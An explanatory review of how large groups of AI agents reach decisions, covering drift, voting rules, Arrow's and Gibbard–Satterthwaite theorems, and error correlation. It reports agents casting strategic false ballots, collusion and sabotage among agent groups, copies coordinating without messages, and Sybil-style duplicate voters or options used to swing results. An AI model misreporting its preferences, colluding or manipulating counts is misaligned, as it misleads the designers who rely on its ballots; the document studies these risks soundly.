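# Collective decisions by large groups of AI agents: voting, negotiation and drift from what designers intended

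## How groups of AI agents decide, and what counts as drift

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text) that receives information, makes choices and acts on them, for example by running code, sending messages or agreeing to a sale. A population is a set of agents whose choices affect one another, or whose answers someone combines into one result. Agents in a population can differ a lot even when they all run on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent in a team by its model, the role its instructions give it, its tools, the other agents it can reach and the tasks it starts with. In the paper's set-up, each agent works in its own conversation, cannot see the others' reasoning, and learns about them only through messages and files in a shared folder.

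Large populations of AI agents are cheap to create because software is easy to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer pays the enormous cost of training once and can then spread it over millions of running copies. In February 2025, the paper still described groups of advanced agents as "relatively rare".

That description is now out of date. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and none went back to its human for approval, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI used a far larger group of agents to solve an open problem in mathematics by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. The successful group had around 10,000 agents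 running at once, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The work on that problem took 2.7 million messages, and the proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. Smaller groups are now available as ordinary products. For example, Google's *Swarm* lets a programmer set several named agents to work on parts of one task, with a shared message board and a separate agent that checks the results.

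### Four ways of reaching a decision

In the simplest method, each agent answers alone, and an aggregation rule (a fixed procedure such as majority vote) combines their answers into one. For example, if nine agents read the same contract and six call a clause risky, the group's answer under majority vote is "risky".

Designers can also let the agents talk before they vote. If the same nine agents first post their reasons in a shared channel, the six may grow to nine or shrink to two by the time of the vote. Each agent's vote now depends on what it has read from the others, including how many seem to be on each side.

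Negotiation produces a deal only when every party accepts the terms, so there are no votes to count. In one of Anthropic's test markets, a seller's agent asked about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Either side could have walked away, so no majority could have forced the price on the other.

A population of agents can drift into agreement that nobody told it to reach. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, study this with the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words. If the words match, both gain points, and if they differ, both lose points. An agent remembers only its last five encounters. The scoring rewards only a match with the current partner, and the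 agents never learn that they belong to a group, as Quadir notes, writing about the study for City St George's, University of London. Yet in nearly every run the whole population ended up using the same word.

Real systems mix these methods, and some rely on something outside the group for the last step. OpenAI's mathematicians gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, let the agents talk within their groups, and then used another AI system to share the most useful insights between groups. The final proof was then put into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so its correctness wasn't decided by a vote. This took a further 17 hours of work.

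### Four baselines for drift

Drift is a gap between what a group ends up doing and some stated baseline. The word is useless without the baseline, and at least four are in use:

- The solo baseline is what the members choose when someone asks each of them alone. To measure it, a researcher puts the question to many fresh copies and records the share that picks each option.
- The even-start baseline is what the group settles on when it begins evenly split. Measuring it takes repeated runs of the whole group, since a single run might have gone the other way by luck.
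- The correct answer is available only where a question has one and somebody can find it out. Lean supplies it for a proof. For a matter of opinion there may be nothing to supply.
- The designers' goal is whatever the people who set up the group wanted from it, which may be accuracy, but may equally be caution, low cost or a fair price.

The solo baseline records how an agent answers with nobody to react to. In the even-start baseline, agents begin evenly split and react to one another, which can strengthen or even reverse a faint leaning. Flint and colleagues found that some populations settled on a word their members had disfavoured at the outset.

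Another difficulty is that designers may have more than one goal. Srinivasan and colleagues asked teams to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both with their data, so the experiment measured which goal each team gave up. A group can also miss its goal without any member doing its job badly. In 2026 Anthropic ran a second market, in which agents swapped books on behalf of employees, with the aim that everyone would take home something they would enjoy. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) found that the agents traded well but that the market fell short, mostly because the agents knew too little about the employees' tastes.

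A group can drift from one baseline while matching another, as an invented example shows. Ten agents screen card payments and must say "block" or "allow". The designers have told them to block any payment with a credible sign of fraud, and accept that this will stop some honest customers. When each agent sees one particular payment alone, seven of the ten say "allow". When the designers rerun the group discussion a hundred times from a five–five split, ninety runs end in "allow". In the actual discussion, the first few messages happen to argue for blocking, the other agents follow them, and the group blocks the payment, which turns out to be fraudulent. The group has drifted from both its solo baseline and its even-start baseline, but it has given the correct answer and met the designers' goal.

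Suppose instead that the payment was legitimate and looked odd only because it came from a new address abroad, but every message and vote was the same. The group's answer would then be wrong, and the seven agents who said "allow" on their own would be right. The designers would still have got what they asked for, because they had chosen to accept false alarms.

Drift from the solo baseline is not a fault in itself, and is often the reason for having a discussion. Flint and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate between two agents made their answers considerably more accurate. If discussion never changed any answers, designers could skip it and count the first ones. Designers want the agents to move towards the correct answer or the goal, and they cannot tell whether that happened by comparing results with the solo baseline alone.

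### What "misalignment" means in these studies

Most writing on AI safety calls a system misaligned when it acts against what people intend or value. Studies of groups of AI agents use the word for several different kinds of mismatch, so a reader who assumes the usual meaning will misread some of these studies.

Flint and colleagues define collective misalignment as a gap between a group's outcome and the preferences of its individual members, so it is drift from the solo baseline. They state that they measure this gap within the coordination game and that it should not be read as a departure from human values. A population does no harm by converging on one of two equally usable words. The finding matters because the same mechanism could operate on a choice with real consequences, but that is an extrapolation from the experiment.

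In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) use the even-start baseline. They had groups of 50 agents, all running Google's Gemma 3 27B, choose between two positions on gender: self-identification or classification by biological sex. Groups that began evenly split consistently moved to self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents began in favor of classification by biological sex, virtually every run ended there. The researchers call this second outcome collective misalignment because the group has departed from where it goes without an initial majority, regardless of which position is right.

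The same group can be misaligned under one of these definitions and not the other. Suppose a population starts evenly split and settles on the option that its members disfavour when alone. By Flint and colleagues' definition, it is misaligned. By De Marzo and colleagues' definition, this is its natural behaviour, and it would become misaligned if a lopsided start carried it back to the option its members prefer when alone. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that "individual-level alignment provides no guarantee of collective safety". This follows for any question on which the position reached from an even start is also the safe one. Their experiments show that a group can get stuck on the opposite side, but which side is safe has to be judged separately.

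Srinivasan and colleagues come closer to the usual meaning. They score a team's work against the designers' stated safety goal and compare the score with that of a single agent doing the whole job on the same model. Teams did worse in most of their tests. The single agent is the baseline because, they reason, it behaves as a fully informed and aligned decision-maker would. The comparison therefore doesn't reveal weaknesses that the team shares with the single agent. If the single agent missed a third of the sepsis cases, a team that also missed a third would show no gap.

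### Why testing one agent at a time seemed enough

Developers have mostly tested their models one at a time. Hammond and colleagues give two decent reasons for this: groups of advanced agents were rare or confined to tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses, and the simpler problem of making even one agent safe was far from solved.

Game theory explains why this habit works in some settings and fails in others. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can adopt a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a designer can perfect the player without knowing whom it will face. That guarantee disappears when the players need to coordinate. Driving on the left or the right is safe if everyone does the same, but a driver who has only learned to drive on the left is dangerous among drivers who keep to the right.

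Hammond and colleagues tested this by training one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Each specially trained copy would have passed a test on its own country's rules. The experimenters chose clashing rules on purpose, so the experiment shows that good individual results don't rule out such clashes, but not how often they arise in practice.

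This is a case of miscoordination, in which agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together. It is one of three kinds of failure in their taxonomy, which sorts failures by what the agents want and by whether the designers want them to cooperate. Agents have the same objective if they are on a team that wins or loses together, but not if they each want a prize that only one can win.

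Conflict occurs when agents whose objectives differ but partly overlap reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning. If a seller would take anything above $40 for a bike, a buyer would pay up to $80, and their agents fail to agree, that is conflict, even if the agents were polite throughout.

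Collusion is cooperation where the designers, or society, wanted competition. The standard example is sellers' agents learning to keep prices high together, and Hammond and colleagues give a real case from the German retail petrol market.

They expect better communication to make miscoordination rarer, but more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse, because those failures come from what the agents are trying to achieve. They also list seven risk factors that can bring about these three failures, including private information, feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another, and small changes that spread through a network.

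Drift is not always a failure in this taxonomy. In the naming game, all the agents end up matching and collecting points, so there is no miscoordination or conflict, even when the population has settled on a word that its members disfavoured. Checking only for the three failures would miss this drift. Failures can also occur without drift from the solo baseline, so checking only for drift would miss a group of sellers' agents that each favour high prices when asked alone and then keep prices high together.

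Hammond and colleagues' report makes three arguments against relying on single-agent tests. Agents that faithfully serve their principals (the people or organisations they act for) may still conflict because their principals want different things. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound as they pass through many. Agents may also be able to do together what none of them can do alone, including things their developers tested for and ruled out in each.

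In 2025 much of this was argument and analogy, but experiments have since supported parts of it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of its own Claude agents. Srinivasan and colleagues found that single-agent results did not predict how a team using the same model would behave. One model they tested had the widest gap between team and single agent on one task and the narrowest on another. Testing a small group may not be enough either. In one of Flint and colleagues' cases, the population went against its members' own preference only when it had six or more agents.

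## Voting rules, their limits and strategic ballots

When agents answer independently and a fixed rule combines their answers, the choice of rule can determine the result. The same agents with the same views can produce three different winners under three common rules. Few builders of agent systems seem to have considered this choice carefully. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems and found that most either let one agent decide or counted first choices. As far as they could tell, every system that held a vote used plurality or a close variant.

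### Five rules and one set of ballots

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, give exact versions of five common rules:

- Plurality: each agent's first choice gets one point, and the option with the most points wins, even if it has well under half of them.
- Borda: with *m* options, each ballot gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero for its last. The highest total wins.
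- Instant-runoff: the option with the fewest first places drops out, and its ballots pass to the next surviving option on each. This repeats until one option is left.
- Approval: each agent marks every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins.
- Pairwise majority: the counter compares every pair of options by asking which one more agents rank higher. In the version that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use, called Copeland, an option gets one point for each pair it wins and half a point for each tie.

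Suppose 100 agents have to advise a hospital on its old booking software. Plan A replaces it all at once, plan B replaces it in stages, and plan C keeps it for another year. Forty agents rank the plans A, B, C. Another 35 rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 25 rank them B, C, A.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 40, C 35, B 25 | A |
| Instant-runoff | B drops out, then C 60, A 40 | C |
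| Borda | B 125, C 95, A 80 | B |
| Pairwise majority | B beats A by 60–40 and C by 65–35 | B |

Approval voting can elect any of the three plans, depending on how many each agent approves, even when every agent votes truthfully. If every agent approves only its favourite, the count is the same as plurality and A wins. If every agent approves its top two, B wins with approval from all 100 agents. If the 25 agents that rank B first approve their top two and everyone else approves only one, C wins with 60 approvals.

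Every count is correct, so the designer's choice of rule has determined the result the hospital gets. Whether it was a good choice depends on what the designer wanted. Plurality picks the plan that 60 of the agents put last. Instant-runoff eliminates the only plan that nobody puts last, because few agents put it first. Borda and pairwise majority both pick the compromise, but Borda can also reject an option that most agents rank first. If three agents rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B beats A by seven points to six, even though three of the five agents put A first.

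Some evidence favours Borda for finding a compromise. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) used simulated preferences to compare rules for picking one written statement from many. By the paper's own measure, Borda chose the best statements of the standard rules and plurality chose the worst, doing worse than a random pick. The same order held on collections of real preference data.

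### Majorities that go round in a circle

Pairwise majority seems the safest of these rules because a plan that beats every rival head to head has a strong claim to win. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet criticised both Borda and plurality for passing over such a plan, as *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) recounts, and proposed reading the head-to-head results off the ranked ballots. An option that wins all its comparisons, as B does in the hospital example, is called the Condorcet winner.

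Some sets of ballots have no Condorcet winner. Three agents are enough:

- Agent 1 ranks A, B, C.
- Agent 2 ranks B, C, A.
- Agent 3 ranks C, A, B.

Among three agents ranking options A, B and C, two may prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. Each agent's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A related problem, the discursive dilemma, can arise when a group votes on several linked yes-or-no questions.

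In a cycle, the option that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the winner. If the agents first vote on A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. A program that has its agents compare proposals two at a time and keep the better one is holding this kind of vote, so the order in which it fetches the proposals could decide the outcome.

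The hospital ballots avoid a cycle because the plans lie on a scale from most change to least, and every agent likes plans less the further they are from its favourite. When preferences have this shape, pairwise majority always produces a winner if the number of agents is odd, but may produce a tie if it is even. In the three-agent example no such scale exists, because every option comes last on somebody's ballot.

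### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cycle is not just a fault of one rule that a cleverer rule could fix. The theorem concerns any procedure that takes the rankings of two or more agents over at least three options and returns a ranking for the group. Arrow showed that no such procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of rankings.
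- Collective rationality: the result is a consistent order from top to bottom, with no cycles.
- Unanimity: if every agent ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of X and Y depends only on how the agents order X and Y, and not on where they put Z.
- Non-dictatorship: no single agent's ranking becomes the group's ranking whatever the others think.

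Plurality, Borda and instant-runoff all violate independence, as the hospital ballots show. Under plurality, A beats C by 40 to 35, but if every agent moved B to the bottom of its ranking without changing its order of A and C, C would win by 60 to 40. Under instant-runoff, C wins, but if every agent moved A to the bottom, B would beat C by 65 to 35. Under Borda, B leads C by 125 points to 95, but if the 35 agents who rank C first moved A from last place to second, B would fall to 90 points, behind C, even though no agent had changed its order of B and C.

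Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but violates collective rationality, because it can produce a cycle. Copeland scores turn the same pairwise comparisons into an order but violate independence, because an option's score depends on how it does against every other option.

Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to approval voting, because approval ballots are not rankings. Zhao and colleagues list range voting, in which agents give each option a score, as satisfying independence, and approval voting is range voting with only two scores. Approval voting therefore satisfies independence as long as each agent judges each option without considering the others. An agent that approves the better half of the options it sees will change its cutoff when somebody adds a bad option, and independence then fails for approval voting too.

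Putting one agent in charge meets every condition except non-dictatorship. This was the most popular method in Zhao and colleagues' survey, under names such as "leader", "judge" and "planner". A designer can also give up the unrestricted domain condition. If the options lie on a scale, as budgets or dates often do, an odd number of agents can use pairwise majority without creating cycles.

### Ballots that misstate preferences

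So far every agent has voted sincerely. A strategic ballot misstates the voter's preferences to get a result the voter prefers. Agents have a reason to cast one when they serve people with different interests or when each is pushing its own proposal.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give an example with three agents voting by plurality, where ties go to X first and then to Y. One agent votes for X and another for Y. The third ranks the options Z, Y, X. If it votes honestly for Z, each option gets one vote and X, its last choice, wins the tie. If it votes for Y instead, Y wins by two votes to one.

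Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that opportunities for strategic voting are nearly unavoidable. Their theorem applies when agents may hold any ranking of the options, the same ballots always produce the same single winner, at least three options can each win under some set of ballots, and no agent is a dictator. Under any such rule, there is at least one situation in which an agent gets a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking while everyone else's ballots stay fixed.

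Dropping one of the conditions can remove the incentive to vote strategically, but it usually has a drawback. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. Drawing one ballot at random and following it also removes that reason, since a voter whose ballot is drawn gets what it wrote down, but this can make the group less accurate. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on a large multiple-choice exam, ten GPT-4 agents (an older OpenAI model) scored 82.5% with plurality voting and 75.6% when the answer came from one agent's ballot. The difference was under half a percentage point for three of the eight models tested.

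The theorem shows that an opportunity for strategic voting must exist, but not how often one arises or how hard it is to find. The hospital vote contains a different kind of opportunity, which only a group of voters can exploit.

Under instant-runoff, plan C wins the hospital vote, which is the worst result for the 40 agents that want plan A. If eight of them change their ballots to B, A, C, the first count becomes C 35, B 33, A 32. Plan A is eliminated, its 32 ballots transfer to B, and B beats C by 65 to 35. All eight prefer B to C, so they get a better result by misstating their preferences.

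With only seven false ballots, the first count is C 35, A 33, B 32, so B still drops out and C still wins. One agent acting alone cannot change the winner either. Unlike the single voter of the theorem, the eight agents succeed only as a coalition. But if seven agents have already switched, the eighth can change the winner by itself, and it is then the voter whose existence Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved.

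The false ballots are not obviously bad for the group, since they move the result from C to B, which 65 of the 100 agents prefer to C and which two other rules would have chosen. The 35 agents that wanted C are worse off. Designers who read the ballots as a record of what the agents thought will also wrongly conclude that 33 agents favour a staged replacement, when only 25 do.

### Copies that think alike

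Eight human voters would normally have to talk to each other to do this, but copies of one model might not. This is an inference from how such agents work, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' design cannot test it because it puts only one model voter in each election.

Copies with the same instructions and the same information tend to reason alike. If one of the 40 A-first agents works out that B, A, C is the better ballot, others probably will too. In this example they don't have to agree on how many will cast it, because any number of false ballots from eight to 40 elects B. Even if each of the 40 had only a 30% chance of casting the false ballot, independently of the others, at least eight would do so about 94% of the time. With a 10% chance each, the figure is about 4%.

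Thinking alike would also make the search much easier. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give a formula in which the number of joint ballots a coalition can cast grows exponentially with its size. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, so eight voters have about 43 quadrillion possible combinations. A copy that expects the others to cast the same ballot as it does has only 120 to consider.

But similar reasoning can also make strategic voting fail. With the same ballots, A wins under plurality. The 35 C-first agents and the 25 B-first agents all rank A last, and either group could stop A by voting for the other's plan. But if both groups switch, the count is A 40, B 35, C 25, and A wins again. They would have needed to agree on which group should switch, which they can't infer just from running on the same model.

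Strategic voting can also backfire when too many agents do it. Under Borda, plan B wins with sincere ballots, and the C-first agents might try to hurt it by ranking B last, behind A. If up to 22 of them do this, B still wins. If 23 or more do, A wins, which is the worst result for all of them. C never wins, however many take part. A group of copies that had learned the general idea of "burying" a rival, but hadn't calculated the effect, would all rank B last and so elect A.

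All these plans depend on knowing roughly how the others will vote, so a designer can make strategic voting harder by collecting ballots in secret and all at once. Secrecy protects less when the agents are copies of each other than when they are strangers, because a copy can guess another's ballot by asking itself how it would vote with the other's instructions.

### Tests of strategic behaviour

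Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' benchmark tests how well a single model identifies chances to gain by misreporting its preferences. It has 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options, spread evenly over the five rules. The prompt gives the model its own true ranking, everyone else's ballots, the rule and the tie-break. Misreporting could benefit the model in exactly half of the elections. A program checks every ballot the model could cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, to identify all those that would improve its result. The same elections come with four framings: a request for a sincere vote, a request for the best possible result, an added statement that honesty matters, and a description of the model as an expert in voting theory.

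The paper reports baselines but no scores for any model. A voter that always tells the truth finds none of the untruthful ballots that would get it a better result, and the checking program finds all of them. A voter that picks valid ballots at random finds one in 22% of the elections that have one. The figure is 30% under instant-runoff and 13% under Borda. A model that scored 25% overall would therefore be only slightly better than random.

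The baselines don't show which rules are safest. The designers balanced the elections so that half could be manipulated under every rule, so the results don't show how often manipulation would normally be possible. A low score for random ballots also doesn't reliably predict how well a voter that can learn will do. In an earlier study cited by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for those networks to exploit and instant-runoff comparatively hard, the reverse of what random ballots would suggest.

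Matching is a task related to voting. Agents on one side of a market (say, students) submit rankings of places on the other side (schools), and a procedure pairs them up. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, ran such markets with five agents on each side, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easiest to lie strategically. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to matching, because it assumes that agents may rank the overall outcomes in any order, whereas each student cares only about its own place. Some matching procedures therefore can, and do, make honesty the students' best policy.

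One of them is deferred acceptance. Students apply to schools in the order they rank them, but schools accept them only provisionally, so a student loses nothing by trying for a popular school first. Under the Boston procedure, named after the city that used it to assign school places, acceptances are final immediately. A student rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full, so they can do better by ranking a safer school first.

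The agents told the truth much less often under the Boston procedure than under the others, and those that misreported generally got better places as a result. They did badly under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, a more complicated procedure. It finds students who temporarily held a place, pushed someone else out and then lost the place anyway, cancels that application for each of them, and runs the matching again. Misreporting can get an agent a better place under this procedure for some sets of preferences. Hoshino and colleagues included two such sets, but even there the agents that misreported often ended up with worse places. The researchers could not tell whether those agents had misunderstood the rules or reasoned too cleverly about them.

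In the two manipulable markets, the agents were honest 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, where lying couldn't help them, and 87% of the time under the adjusted version, where it could. People in an earlier experiment with the same preferences were honest about 55% and 70% of the time, respectively. The agents were more honest than people under both procedures, but people, unlike the agents, were more honest under the adjusted version.

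This is consistent with agents following incentives when they can recognize them, but other factors also mattered. Honesty is also the best policy under a procedure in which students trade places in cycles, yet Gemini agents mostly told the truth only 70 to 90% of the time under it. GPT-5.2 agents were less truthful under several of the procedures when the story was about jobs than when it was about schools, although the underlying problem was identical. A designer who relies on a strategy-proof rule should still check that the agents recognize it as strategy-proof. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting turned off, so these results are weak evidence of how a model that reasons at length would behave.

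Hoshino and colleagues also saw agents mention the names of the procedures and their best strategies in their reasoning, although the instructions had given neither. If a strategy appears in the textbooks a model was trained on, every copy of the model already has it, so copies could act in step without passing it to one another.

### Duplicate identities

The rules so far depend on a correct count of the voters, which is much harder to get for software than for people in a room. An agent that can register a second account can vote twice, and its owner can start another thousand copies for little more than the cost of running them. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

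In the hospital vote under plurality, plan C trails plan A by 40 to 35. Six extra agents that rank C first make C win by 41 to 40. Under pairwise majority or Borda, 31 extra agents ranking C, B, A are enough to make C win. Switching from plurality to either rule increases the number of extra agents needed but does not prevent the attack, because all three rules treat all ballots alike and cannot distinguish 31 new voters from one voter casting 31 ballots under different identities.

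The duplicates can change a result while voting their true preferences, so a test for strategic ballots would not detect them. They also don't need to persuade other agents, whereas planted agents with fixed opinions change a result by influencing the others.

Duplicate options can manipulate a Borda count as well as duplicate voters can. Suppose a supporter of plan C proposes C2, a reworded copy, and every agent ranks it directly below C. With four options, a Borda ballot gives three, two, one and zero points, so C now wins with 195 points to B's 190, A's 120 and C2's 95. Without C2, it would have taken 31 extra voters for C to win. This is a serious weakness when agents write the proposals as well as vote on them, so Borda's good record with compromises is not enough reason by itself to adopt it. The duplicate does not change the pairwise majority result, since B still beats both versions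 of C by 65 to 35.

The usual defence against duplicate voters is to tie votes to something harder to copy than an agent. A designer can allow one vote for each person or company that the agents serve, however many agents each of them runs. The designer must then check who owns the agents, which is at least a familiar problem. When one designer runs the whole group, there may be no attacker, but duplicates still add votes. If a group has seven copies of one model and three of another, the first model in effect has seven of the ten votes, which the designer may not have intended.

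### Does the rule matter when language models vote?

The hospital ballots were chosen to make the rules disagree. If every agent ranks the same option first, plurality, Borda, instant-runoff and pairwise majority all elect it, and with only two options they all reduce to a simple majority. Agents that run on the same model often agree, so the choice of rule probably matters less for them than the theory suggests.

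In early tests, Zhao and colleagues used a module they built, called GEDI, to count the same ballots under different voting rules, with groups of ten agents answering exam questions. On the main exam, ten GPT-4 agents scored 82.5% with plurality and 81.9% with each of the five other ranked methods. Asking agents for numerical scores instead of rankings changed accuracy more, and often lowered it. With Mistral 7B, a small model, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from about 72% to 53%, for example.

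*When Agents Disagree* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested voting rules on harder material and found slightly larger gaps between them. Five agents diagnosed simulated patients from a list of 49 diseases. The agents in each group ran on the same model but had different instructions for how to reason. For four of the five models tested, seven voting rules gave results within two percentage points of each other. For the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the best and worst rules were about five points apart.

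The differences were wider when the agents' first choices were not unanimous. In those cases, adding up the agents' probabilities for each disease beat plurality by 2.5 to 5.6 points for four of the models and lost by half a point for the fifth. This fits the theory, because plurality counts only first choices, and second choices can help only when first choices differ. But it conflicts with the GEDI result for numerical scores, so designers would have to test the ballot on their own model.

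These questions all have a correct answer. For questions of preference, the evidence comes from simulated elections. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, set up a referendum on public transport in Chicago, with one agent for each of the city's 77 community areas. The agents chose among 27 combinations of bus fare, sales tax and charges on drivers. They voted in three ways: by ranking five policies for an instant-runoff count, by approving exactly five, and by approving as many as they liked.

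With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the voter, the same policy won under all three voting rules. It combined a 1% sales tax, a 75-cent fare and a 50-cent charge for drivers. It also won all ten repeated instant-runoff votes. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as the voter, it won only four of ten, and a version with half the sales tax won the other six. The choice of model mattered more here than the choice of rule, though the three rules were compared in only one round in one city, and plurality and Borda were not among them. The results suggest that choosing the model may deserve more of a designer's attention than choosing the voting rule.

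Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, in *Generative AI voting* (2024; journal version February 2026), found that the voting rule had a larger effect. They created more than 50,000 model voters, each with the background and opinions of a real person, and had them vote in 363 real elections. These included American presidential contests and a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau on spending part of a public budget. They tested how closely the model voters matched the people they represented.

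Individual votes matched 84.5% of the time in the two-way American contests. In the Aarau vote, which had a long list of projects, the figure was about 6% on the researchers' measure, which compares choices pair by pair. The overall results of the vote matched much more closely than the individual ballots did, and the size of the difference depended on how the ballots were counted.

The usual method for such budgets is to fund the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. Aarau used equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's share only on projects that voter supported. A project is funded if its supporters' shares can pay for it. On average, the results of equal shares and another proportional method matched the human results about 70% of the time, which was 31.6% higher than for the usual method.

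Part of this advantage arises because equal shares tends to fund many cheap projects, which need few supporters and so stay funded despite changes in who votes and how. With more winners, two lists also have more chances to overlap. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage fell to 22.8%, which is still substantial. However, they measured how stable results are when voters are badly imitated, not whether the results are right, and a rule that always funded the same projects regardless of the ballots would also look perfectly stable.

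The same study casts doubt on the assumption, made when comparing voting rules, that agents have fixed preferences which each rule merely counts differently. When Majumdar and colleagues changed the ballot format, for example from picking one project to sharing out points, GPT-4o mini's choices were only 74% consistent, compared with 97% for people. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) had similarly found, with 180 model voters and 24 projects in Zurich, that the outcome changed with both the voting method and the order in which the projects were listed.

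Switching voting rules can change a result both because the votes are counted differently and because the agents fill in a different ballot differently. Recounting old ballots under a new rule shows only the first effect. To see both, the designer has to ask the agents to vote again, preferably with the options in a different order each time.

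## Why more voters may add little: shared errors and discussion

The usual argument for asking many agents rests on a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter got the question wrong does not change the chance that another did. Under these assumptions, a majority vote among *n* voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as *n* grows.

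The formula adds up the probabilities of every result in which more than half the voters are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time.

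With more than two options, a vote can find the correct answer even if each agent is right less than half the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a vote among independent agents approaches certainty of being correct as the group grows, as long as each agent is more likely to give the correct answer than any other. If agents pick the correct answer 40% of the time and two wrong ones 30% each, a large enough group will almost always elect the correct one. If a wrong answer has the 40%, the group will almost always elect that instead. This applies to copies of one model on every question, because their answers differ only through the randomness in how the model generates text. A vote among a thousand copies is therefore very likely to pick the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong.

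### The effective number of voters

Independence is the assumption that fails most clearly for AI agents. To measure how far it fails, researchers mark each model's answers to the same questions as right or wrong and compare the models in pairs. The phi coefficient, φ, is the correlation between two models' marks. It is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions. Two models that are each wrong on 30 of 100 questions would share about nine errors if they erred independently. If they share 17, φ is (0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.38.

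A formula that the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 converts the average φ among *k* voters into an effective number of voters, meaning the number of independent voters that would carry as much information:

effective voters = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The formula is based on how much the share of correct votes varies from one question to the next. In a large group of independent voters, errors largely cancel out, so this share stays close to its average. When voters tend to make the same errors, those errors don't cancel, so the share keeps varying however many voters there are. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it.

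| Average φ | 9 voters | 101 voters | 1,000 voters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 101 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 2.55 | about 2.6 |
| 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation that relates the effective number of voters to the group's accuracy. If each voter is right 60% of the time and φ is 0.391, a group of nine would be right about 62% of the time, and an unlimited number of voters about 63%. Nine independent voters would be right 73% of the time.

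The approximation can be far off because the same φ can arise in different ways. Suppose agents are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Each agent's overall accuracy is 60%, but a very large group gets the ordinary questions right and the misleading ones wrong, so it scores 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

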